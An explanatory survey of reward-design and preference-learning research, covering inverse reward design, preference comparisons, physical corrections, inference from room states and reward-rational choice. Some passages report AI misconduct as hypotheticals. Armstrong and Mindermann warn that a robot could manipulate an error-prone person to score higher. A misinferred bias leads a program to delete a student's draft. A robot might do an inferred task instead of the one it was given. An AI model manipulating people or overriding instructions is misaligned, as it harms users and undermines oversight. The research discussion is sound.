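The idea builds on a problem posed by Satinder Singh Baveja, later one of the center's co-investigators. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward function a designer should give a learning agent when judging the results by some other measure. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The researchers scored it only on how often it was not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave a hungry animal −0.05 points if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not, although the score did not count thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone penalized thirst in this way. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis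 stated the general lesson that when an agent has limited abilities, its designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

A *reward design problem* in this sense has four parts: the true reward, a model of the environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer could write down, and a prediction of how the agent would behave under each proxy. The designer looks for the proxy that leads the agent to score highest on the true reward.

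In Singh and colleagues' work, the reward function the designer writes, called the proxy, differs from the true reward because the agent is limited. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adapted the problem to cases where the two differ because the designer makes mistakes. The robot may also operate in an environment other than the one the designer had in mind. *Inverse reward design* means inferring the true reward from the proxy and the environment the designer had in mind.

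In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design*, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered. An earlier abstract of the paper used a more ordinary case, in which a reward function written for clean roads makes a car drive too fast on snow.

### From one proxy to many possible rewards

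As in Abbeel and Ng's work, the reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown true weights w. Let φ̃ be the feature totals the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it followed the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is noisily rational about the choice of proxy:

P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

The product w · φ̃ is the true reward that the proxy earns in training, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ̃) for all the proxies the designer could have written. By Bayes' theorem, the robot's belief is then

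P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is its belief before it saw the proxy.

Suppose the training map has one route over dirt and one over grass. The designer can write only two proxies, one for each route, and chooses the dirt one. Under hypothesis A, the dirt route is worth 1 point and the grass route 0. Under hypothesis B, both are worth 1. The dirt route earns 1 point under either hypothesis, so without Z the designer's choice would not favor one over the other. But under B the designer had no reason to prefer this proxy. With β = 1, the probability of choosing it is 0.73 under A and 0.5 under B. If the robot starts with equal confidence in both hypotheses, its belief in A rises to 0.59.

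Z is easy to calculate with two proxies, but a real designer can choose from infinitely many sets of weights. The robot would have to solve a planning problem for each set to find out how it would behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each, and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate w itself in the sum helped.

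The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths, which turns the calculation into maximum entropy IRL, an existing robotics method from Ziebart and colleagues. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, treats this behavior as β identical expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on them. The more the robot trusts its designer, the higher β is.

### Going around the lava

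The training map has no lava, so the robot's lava total there is zero under every proxy. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero both in the exponential and in Z, so the robot learns nothing about that weight from the proxy. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, its belief about lava does not change, while its belief about dirt and grass becomes more precise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation, where "some of the apples are red" suggests that others are not, because the speaker could have said "all". Leaving out lava has no such implication, because including it would have changed nothing in training.

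The robot still has to use its uncertainty when it plans. Suppose crossing a square of lava saves 4 points of travel time, and the robot thinks lava itself is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Compared with going around, crossing is worth −6, 4 or 14. The average is 4, so a robot that plans for the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a sample of possible rewards from its belief and choose the path that does best under the worst of them. The worst case for crossing is −6, so this robot goes around.

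They compared several ways of doing this. The robot could take the worst reward for the path as a whole or separately at each step. Taking it at each step was much more reliable, probably because the robot then needs only one sampled reward that gives lava a low value. When the robot takes the worst reward for the whole path, a single sampled reward has to give the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

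Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot compares every option with one of them, it will choose that one unless another is better under every sampled reward. A robot that compares everything with its starting position will tend to stay put when it is very unsure. The researchers got the best results by comparing with the average features from training, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. They suspected that this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

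### What happened in Lavaland

The training maps in the experiments were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers compared the cautious robot with one that took the proxy literally, and counted how often each entered lava.

In the two easier conditions, the robot's sensors could identify each kind of terrain. One condition added lava, which the proxy did not penalize. In the other, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but the first read lava as the target and the second read it as grass. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the first sensor could head for the lava. The cautious robot recognized that a proxy using the second sensor would have worked equally well in training, so it went to a target that both sensors confirmed. In both conditions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

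In the harder conditions, the robot had no lava feature. It received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The cautious robot still mostly avoided lava, because many rewards that fitted the known terrains equally well gave lava very different values. The results were about as good as when the robot could identify lava.

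In the last condition, a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, and on most maps there was a fair chance that it would mistake at least one lava square for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the rates only as a bar chart, with a scale that goes up to 40% of runs for the two easier conditions and 80% for the two harder ones. The result is discouraging for practice because many robots classify what they see before deciding what to do.

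The easier results probably also overstate the method's performance somewhat. Hadfield-Menell (2021) retells the experiment in his PhD thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, and says the researchers first tried six versions of the cautious planner on those same two conditions and kept the best.

### The price of caution

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the numerical example above, the robot loses 4 points by going around if the strange ground is harmless and 14 if it is worth 10. The Lavaland experiments counted only runs that touched lava, so they did not measure this loss, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. A household robot comes across new objects all the time and would be of little use if it avoided them all.

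The method also needs a suitable set of possible rewards. If the robot described terrain only by red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably could not express what the designer wanted, and inference could not fix that. This is close to Carey's objection about the off switch, that the designers still have to get the robot's initial uncertainty right.

The experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* did not involve real designers. The researchers chose the proxies themselves or drew them at random, and assumed a simple pattern of mistakes. In the published reviews, one referee called the formulation elegant but wanted to see it work on a real problem with a reward function written by a person. Another asked what to do about the prior.

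In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell counted inverse reward design as an example of an assistance game, but said that building current systems as assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought existing methods of Bayesian inference could not track uncertainty well enough for a system capable of posing such a risk. For now, he saw assistance games mainly as a way to identify useful research, such as work on better estimates of uncertainty about what people want.

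### One reward function per environment

A year later, Berkeley researchers used the same mathematics to make reward functions easier to write. Engineers usually test a reward function in several environments, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward function for each environment and had the robot combine them. Assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, the robot multiplies the evidence:

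P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy₁ | w) × ... × P(proxy_N | w)

Averaging the written weights would not work as well. Suppose a robot arm in one room will go around a vase if the penalty for passing close to it is more than 4 points. A designer who writes 5 and one who writes 50 get the same motion, so their proxies provide the same evidence about the true reward. Averaging the weights would imply that the second designer is ten times more worried about the vase.

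Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online. Thirty participants used sliders to set reward weights for five grid maps, either one map at a time or all together. Sixty others did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. The researchers showed participants the desired motion, then measured the regret from using the participants' reward functions in new environments. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate reward functions took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use.

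Part of the improvement in regret could have come from the Bayesian inference alone. To check, Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the single reward functions that participants had written for all the environments together. This lowered regret on the grid maps, but the separate reward functions still did significantly better, both on the grid maps and with the arm.

Further studies on grid maps found smaller reductions, averaging 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map had three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With two kinds, the trade-off was easy with either method, and with all five, each map was as complicated as the whole problem. The reduction in time was clear with five maps, but not with three, seven or nine.

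These are the first results in this line of work from people writing reward functions. They are encouraging, but the participants had an easier task than a real designer because they could see the motion they were aiming for, whereas an engineer has to decide what good behavior looks like. Ratner and colleagues also had the robot plan for the average reward under its belief, so their method makes a reward function easier to write but doesn't make the robot more cautious around lava.

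### Choosing what to ask the designer

The robot in Lavaland never asks its designer questions, although *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes these questions as part of inverse reward design. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had expected such questions to be the next step, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) added them in *Active Inverse Reward Design*.

Their example is a program that buys plane tickets for someone who would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. The designer adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalize overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks the designer to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that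 would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but the designer's choice of the $8 flight shows that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2.

Comparisons between inferior options can reveal much more than the single best choice. With five possible reward functions, naming the best one has 5 possible outcomes, while ranking all five has 120. The program picks the question whose answer should give the most information about the true reward. This favors questions whose answer the program cannot predict but the designer would be sure of, since a nearly random answer gives little information. The designer either chooses from a short list of reward functions or sets one or a few weights while the program fixes the rest.

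Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two problems: choosing among 100 flights described by 20 features, and moving around a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. With as few as five randomly chosen questions, short lists led to less regret in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Results improved substantially when the questions were chosen actively rather than at random. The program could also learn a true reward that depended on combinations of features, although its questions involved only simple weighted sums. But no real designer took part, and the simulated ones made mistakes in exactly the way the program assumed.

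Ratner et al. and Mindermann et al. extended the same method in the same year but gave different reasons. The first paper is about saving effort for robot engineers and does not mention advanced AI. The second presents reward design as a central issue in AI safety and alignment. Shah, its joint first author, had come to the center for its safety research.

Asking questions does not solve the original problem with lava either. Mindermann and colleagues point out that their program interprets every answer by what the robot would do in the training environment, so it cannot learn the weight of a feature that is missing from that environment. They hoped to have the program choose new environments as well as questions, but that could help only if the program could generate an environment with lava in it.

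## Learning what people want from comparisons, corrections and traces

Inverse reward design needs someone who can write a reward function, and most people who own a robot or ride in an autonomous car will never write one. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers in and around the center developed ways to learn what people want from things almost anybody can do. A passenger can pick the better of two drives, someone at a table can push a robot's arm to correct it, and a family leaves signs of its preferences around the house.

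### Comparing two drives

Learning from demonstrations works poorly when people cannot give good ones, as with an aggressive driving maneuver or a robot arm with many joints, two examples from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* by Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017). People also struggle to put a number on how good a movement is. The program in that paper instead shows a person two complete movements and asks which one they prefer. In the dissertation that includes this work, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh contrasts asking someone to rate a maneuver's safety from 1 to 10 with asking which of two maneuvers is safer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, add that what people prefer tends to differ from what they demonstrate. For example, a driver who brakes late may not enjoy riding in a car that does the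 same.

The reward is again a weighted sum of features. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the feature totals of the two drives and w holds the person's weights, then

P(prefers A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · [φ(A) − φ(B)]))

This is the noisily rational formula for two options, with β set to 1. After each answer, the program uses Bayes' theorem to raise the probability of weights that favor the chosen drive.

The program also chooses which two drives to show. It picks the pair that will rule out the most possibilities about what the person wants, even if they give the less informative answer. Suppose a passenger would accept a longer trip if the car kept a wider gap from other traffic, and the program assigns equal probability to 1, 2, 3 and 4 extra minutes as the most they would accept. If the wide-gap trip takes 1.5 minutes longer, a refusal rules out three of the four possibilities, but an acceptance rules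 out only one. If it takes 2.5 minutes longer, either answer rules out two, so the program chooses that comparison.

Real answers can be mistaken, so an answer makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. The program gives each question the score

min{E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)]}

where E averages over its current belief about w. The term 1 − P(A | w) is the share of its probability that w loses if the person answers A, before the program rescales everything to add up to 1. Sadigh and colleagues call the total loss the volume removed. Their program does not pick from a library of recorded drives. It constructs each pair by adjusting the starting positions and the movements of all the cars until it finds a high-scoring question that obeys the laws of motion.

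They proved a limit on how many questions this takes. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best possible strategy removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume. For ε = 0.05, asking about three times as many questions removes at least 95% as much volume. The proof assumes that the program always finds the highest-scoring question and that people make mistakes in the way the formula describes.

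In simulated driving, the program learned the reward faster than a program that did not choose its questions actively and another that did not construct them. Sadigh and colleagues then tried the method with real people and found that their learned reward functions were similar. People may want similar things from a car, or the features may have been too coarse to capture their differences. The simulation tests accuracy better because the researchers knew the simulated driver's weights and could compare the estimate with them.

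The person has to wait while the program constructs a question, so Bıyık and Sadigh had it prepare ten at once. It draws 500,000 random pairs of trajectories and keeps the 200 with the highest scores. The top ten pairs might make nearly identical questions, so one version repeatedly finds the two pairs most similar to each other and discards the less informative one, until ten remain. Preparing questions in batches saves time but can take more questions, since the program cannot use the answer to one question in a batch to choose the next.

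Taken literally, the scoring rule gives the highest possible score to a comparison between two identical drives, even though the program learns nothing from the answer. Each answer has a probability of one half whatever the weights are, so every set of weights loses half its probability. Nearly identical drives cause a milder form of the problem, because a passenger choosing between following distances of 20.0 and 20.1 meters can only guess. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) criticizes methods that ignore how easily people can answer. The measure of information that Mindermann and colleagues used for questions to designers already avoids the problem by giving uninformative questions no credit.

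### Pushing a robot arm

Someone sitting beside a robot arm may push it because it is carrying their coffee too high or tilting the cup. Impedance control, the usual way to control an arm near people, makes the arm behave like a spring attached to its planned path. The arm gives way to the push, then returns to the same path when released, so the person has to push again. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead treated the push as information about how the arm should do its task. They reported better performance with less human effort. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, gave a fuller account that also drew on a 2018 paper by the same four researchers.

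They describe the problem as a POMDP in which the person's weights are the hidden part of the state and each push is an observation. They note that its most general form is an assistance game. But exact methods are far too slow for an arm with seven joints that has to respond while the person is still holding it. The arm therefore keeps only its best estimate of the weights. It also plans as though it will know the true weights one step later, so it never tries something just to learn from the person's reaction.

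When the person pushes, the arm first works out what path they might have wanted. It moves the point where the push occurred and bends the nearby parts of the path smoothly to fit, leaving both ends in place. It then adds up each feature along the corrected path and along the planned one, and changes its weights in the direction of the difference:

new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)]

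Here Φ is the list of feature totals, and α sets how far one push can move the weights. Finally, the arm replans the whole path with the new weights.

Suppose the arm starts with a weight of 0 on height above the table, so it ignores height. Height adds up to 8 along the planned path and 5 along the corrected one. With α = 0.1, the new weight is 0 + 0.1 × (5 − 8) = −0.3. Height now counts against a path, so the arm stays lower for the rest of the task. If it passes a second table, it will stay low there too, unlike an arm that had only bent its path at the first table.

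The rule comes from the noisily rational model. Losey and colleagues assume that people are exponentially more likely to make corrections that increase the reward and take little effort. After some approximations, the most probable weights θ are those that maximize

Σ [R(corrected; θ) − R(planned; θ)] − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far and R is a path's total reward. The first part favors weights that make the corrected paths look better than the planned ones, and the second keeps the weights close to their starting values θ₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule. A large α therefore means that the arm has little confidence in its initial weights.

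Robotics already had versions of this rule. Losey and colleagues point out that it matches one from coactive learning, in which a person improves the robot's path and the robot does better on its next attempt. They derived the rule from a model of a hidden objective and applied it during a task.

In their first user study, ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds, corrected an arm that was carrying a cup. Without correction, the arm would have tilted the cup, carried it too high or taken it over a laptop, depending on the task. Each person worked with an arm that learned and one that used only impedance control. They pushed the learning arm for less time and with less force, and it came closer to the desired behavior. On a seven-point scale, they gave it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other arm, but they did not find it more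 predictable (4.7 against 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

These are large differences for a small study, but the researchers had shown participants the path to aim for, and each task had only one wrong weight. The study shows that people can physically teach an arm a goal they have been given, but not how well the arm would learn their own preferences.

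A push can also teach the arm something by accident. Suppose the push in the example tips the cup slightly, raising total tilt from 0 to 2. The rule then adds 0.2 to the weight on tilt, and the arm starts planning motions that tilt the cup. To prevent this, Losey and colleagues tried a version that updates only the weight on the feature that changed most, which here is height.

Twelve people compared the two versions in a second study. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the arm's final weights closer to the true ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature version was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the right height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. It did not significantly reduce the time they spent pushing or the force they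 used.

CHAI's *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017) presented the original paper as work by one of the center's investigators. In their 2021 account, however, Losey and colleagues stay within robotics. They motivate the method by the wasted effort of pushing an arm that keeps going back to its old path, and they never mention advanced AI.

### Clues in the state of a room

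A robot can find evidence of a person's preferences even when the person is absent. In the main example in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she did not care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now.

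Suppose Alice would walk through the vase half the time if she didn't care about it, and around it 98% of the time if she did. The robot initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. If Alice has crossed the room once, the intact vase raises the probability that she cares from 0.5 to 0.66. If she has crossed it five times, the vase would survive with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, if she didn't care, and 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, if she did, so the probability that she cares rises to 0.97. The robot learns much less about the carpet, which looks the same whether or not Alice has walked on it.

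In general, the robot calculates

P(state now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that could have led to the present state, and θ holds Alice's weights. It calculates the probability of each past with a version of maximum entropy IRL. It then looks for the weights that make the present state most likely and adds them to the reward function it was given, with a setting that controls the balance between the two.

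Shah and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds against two rules for avoiding side effects. One penalizes any change to the features of the room. The other, called relative reachability, penalizes actions that put other states out of reach, as breaking a vase does. The worlds included the room with the vase, one with a toy train that the robot could crush, an orchard where Alice had left two apples in a basket, and one with a train that would stop unless the robot gave it a new battery. The robot had no instructions in the orchard, and its instructions in the battery world did not mention the train.

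| Method | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Battery | Vase Alice never passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the given reward | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Penalize any change | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Infer Alice's preferences | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that penalized any change immediately broke the moving train to keep it in the same place. A robot following either rule for avoiding side effects could not pick apples or replace the battery, because both tasks required changes that nobody had told it to make. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences worked out that she wanted apples in the basket and the train running. But it also wrongly concluded that she disliked batteries, because that explained the one missing battery almost as well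 as a wish to keep the train running.

The last column shows a case where the method fails. Alice started in a corner and had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. As in the lava problem, the robot learns nothing about a feature that made no difference to the behavior that produced its evidence. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it avoided breaking the vase, because it had to consider starting points from which she would have passed it.

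The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. It learns little if it assumes too short a time. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it may misjudge what she wants done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick just two apples, it may conclude that she didn't want them very much.

Shah and colleagues say it was unrealistic to assume that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and to write its features by hand. For instance, a robot in a real house could learn nothing from an intact vase about what people want unless it knew that people who walk into vases break them. The researchers also doubt that a robot should always act on what it infers, because it might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

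This paper has closer ties to AI safety than the work on driving and robot arms. Open Philanthropy helped fund it, and the researchers compared their method with recent proposals for limiting an AI's side effects. They also noted that a robot that looks only for the results of human effort would miss some preferences. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but it isn't there because of their efforts. The researchers thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable AI systems.

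### One formula for many kinds of evidence

In 2020 one researcher at Stanford and two at Berkeley proposed that all these methods have the same structure. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options and the person does not think of themselves as choosing. Each option stands for some behavior by the robot, or for several possible behaviors with a probability for each. If R(c) is the expected reward of the behavior that option c stands for, then

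P(c) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person had. To use a new kind of evidence, a designer has to specify the options and what each one stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call its grounding.

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Push on the arm | Every push the person could have made | The planned path, bent by that push |
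| Off switch | Press it or do nothing | If pressed, the movement so far and then standing still; otherwise, the whole planned movement |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The pasts that lead to that state, all equally likely |

For a comparison, the sum has two terms and the formula becomes the one Sadigh and colleagues used. For a push, the sum covers all the ways the person could have moved the arm. This version leaves out the penalty for effort in Losey and colleagues' model, so it doesn't account for someone pushing gently because a harder push would take more work.

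The formula lets a robot learn from being switched off. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is heading for the nursery. Under hypothesis A, cleaning the nursery is worth 2 points to the owner. Under hypothesis B, the baby is asleep and cleaning is worth −3 points. If the owner presses the off switch, the robot stops and earns no more points. The points it has already earned are the same either way, so they cancel out. With β = 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12, under A and 1/(1 + exp(−3)), or 0.95, under B. If the robot initially assigns A and B equal probability, one press raises the probability of B to 0.89. In the original off-switch game, the press stopped a single action and ended the game, but here the robot can use what it learned to stay out of the nursery next time.

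The formula also explains why the options a person passed over matter. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to a standard model of how listeners interpret speakers. The formula also suggests how to interpret praise and scolding. People tend to reward or punish a robot relative to what they expected, so a scolding should mean that the robot did worse than expected, even if it did fairly well.

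It also shows why some evidence is more informative. When a person chooses between two paths to the same goal, the robot learns which path is better but nothing about the value of the goal. A demonstration is implicitly a choice from among all possible paths, including those that never reach the goal, so it rules out many more reward functions.

### What the formula takes for granted

The off-switch calculation depends on the owner having had a choice. Suppose the owner does nothing because they are asleep. If the robot assumes they were watching and could have pressed the switch, their inaction raises its belief in A, that they want the nursery cleaned, from 0.5 to 0.95. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot may make this kind of mistake when the set of options is unstated.

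Designers could therefore make the formula fit almost any behavior after the fact by choosing suitable options and groundings. Its breadth is useful for organizing the field but is weak evidence that people choose this way. Stronger evidence would require testing its predictions of what people do in new situations, which Jeon and colleagues did not do.

They do offer a justification for the exponential. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε, because people settle for options that are good enough. Of all the patterns of choice with that average shortfall, the exponential one has maximum entropy, so using it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the shortfall. This is a good reason to use the formula when nothing else is known about someone's mistakes, but it does not rule out systematic ones. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model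 of the person, the robot could learn a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

The argument also doesn't justify using the same β everywhere, because β depends on the options as well as the person. Someone whose average shortfall is 0.27 points picks the worse of two options 27% of the time if they differ by 1 point, which gives β = 1. If the options differ by 10 points, the same shortfall means picking the worse one only 2.7% of the time, which gives a β of about 0.36.

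Not every earlier method fitted the formula exactly. Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the room's present state. The general formula instead averages the rewards of those pasts before taking the exponential, then compares the result with those for other states the room could be in, so the two methods can give different answers. Jeon and colleagues had to devise the method for the off switch, because earlier work had not spelled out how a robot could learn a reward from a press during a longer task.

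### Combining the evidence

A shared formula makes it easy to combine several kinds of evidence. The robot multiplies the probabilities of all the choices it has seen, just as Ratner and colleagues multiplied the evidence from separate reward functions. This assumes that the choices are independent once the reward is known. But a person who has pushed a robot arm three times without success may switch it off out of frustration, and the robot would be wrong to treat the shutdown as independent of the pushes.

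Jeon and colleagues worked through an example in which a robot arm must balance an efficient path against distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible sets of weights. A written reward function, interpreted much as in inverse reward design, ruled out many of these, but some of the remaining weights still took the arm too close to the person or the table in new scenes. After an improved path and one comparison, every remaining set produced the right movement in all four scenes. The researchers supplied the answers from weights they had chosen, so the example shows how the evidence combines but doesn't test how well real users would do.

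The example also shows that comparisons work better with some help, because an answer to a question with two options carries at most one bit of information. Singling out one of 1,371 candidates would therefore take at least 11 questions, even with perfect answers. The arm did not need to do this, because many sets of weights lead to the same movement. Roboticists have since used this fact to choose better questions by ignoring differences between weights that would not change what the robot does.

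In another simulation, Jeon and colleagues let a program choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. It gained most from demonstrations at first, when it knew little, and from comparisons later, when only details remained. The simulated people made no mistakes, which probably made both kinds of evidence look more useful than they would be in practice. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), working with Sadigh at Stanford, had already used demonstrations first and comparisons second in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, and tested their method with 15 people on a physical robot. They reasoned that good demonstrations are hard to get, while comparisons alone are a very inefficient way to learn a complicated reward.

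When a robot accepts several kinds of evidence, it can also learn from which kind a person chooses to give. Someone who switches a robot off could have nudged it or told it what to do instead, so switching it off suggests that a small correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of evidence a meta-choice and model it with the same exponential formula.

These methods still need suitable features. Losey and colleagues gave their robot arm two or three that participants could easily understand, such as the angle of a cup, and acknowledged that real tasks would involve more features, some of them much less intuitive. If a person pushes the arm for a reason that its features don't capture, the update can only change the weights on the features it has.

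## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong

Every method so far infers what people want by assuming how their wants lead to actions, usually with the noisily rational formula. That formula allows for random slips but not for systematic errors, such as always expecting a job to take less time than it does. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere studied what goes wrong when people don't behave as a robot's model predicts, and whether the robot could learn a better model from data.

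### Opposite rewards, the same bet

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) reached the most pessimistic result, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They did the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI helped fund it.

One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. The odds of that in a random hand are 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want to win and believe from the cards that she will, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls either way, even though the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this hand.

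To make the point general, Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* as whatever turns a person's reward function into behavior, mistakes included. If the planner is p and the reward function is R, the behavior is p(R). An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function at all can explain it, since the planner might be one that ignores the reward and always acts in that way. Every planner also has a reversed version, −p, which does with R what p would do with −R. Therefore

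(−p)(−R) = p(R)

An owner who wants a clean kitchen and acts sensibly behaves exactly like one who hates clean kitchens and always does the opposite of what they want. The noisily rational formula has the same symmetry, because reversing the signs of β and every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. By making β positive, roboticists had already assumed that people tend to choose what they want.

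Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the problem remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. They agree that in practice we could learn what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. But we would then be assuming that she uses that knowledge sensibly.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. A short program can compute a person's behavior from any explanation, and another can turn that behavior into a silly explanation, such as that the person earns a point for doing whatever they do. The silly explanation is therefore hardly longer than the shortest possible one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the person's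 way of pursuing it also adds very little length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward function from its opposite. They also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the silly one, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without that conjecture, being unable to tell a reward from its opposite is a serious problem for a robot.

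To tell a person's aims from their mistakes, a robot needs normative assumptions about what people probably want or what counts as reasonable behavior, and it can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. The theorem doesn't establish how many a robot would need.

Armstrong and Mindermann also saw a danger in the Berkeley argument that a robot should sometimes disobey an error-prone person. If the robot is scored by the person's reward and the person makes mistakes, the robot could score higher by changing how the person behaves, through manipulation if necessary.

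### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a few such assumptions could achieve. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. A program that allows only for random error cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias could be worse. A program built to assume that the student overvalues short-term pleasure might infer that the student loves writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

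In their method, a neural network acts as the planner, taking a map and a reward function and outputting behavior. Training first adjusts the network until its output matches the demonstrations, then holds the network fixed and adjusts the reward function in the same way. The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two further assumptions. In one version, the program was given the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and had to infer the other 1,000. In the other, it was given none, but the researchers assumed the person was close to optimal. They therefore started with a network that imitated an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

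The simulated demonstrators moved around 14 × 14 grids. One was optimal and one could not see far ahead. One overestimated the risk of slipping and another underestimated it. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but only one of them anticipated being tempted by those rewards. Each of the six also had a noisy version. The table shows average published results for the six original demonstrators and the six noisy ones separately, as a percentage of the best possible reward.

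| Method | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimal person | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes noisily rational person | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

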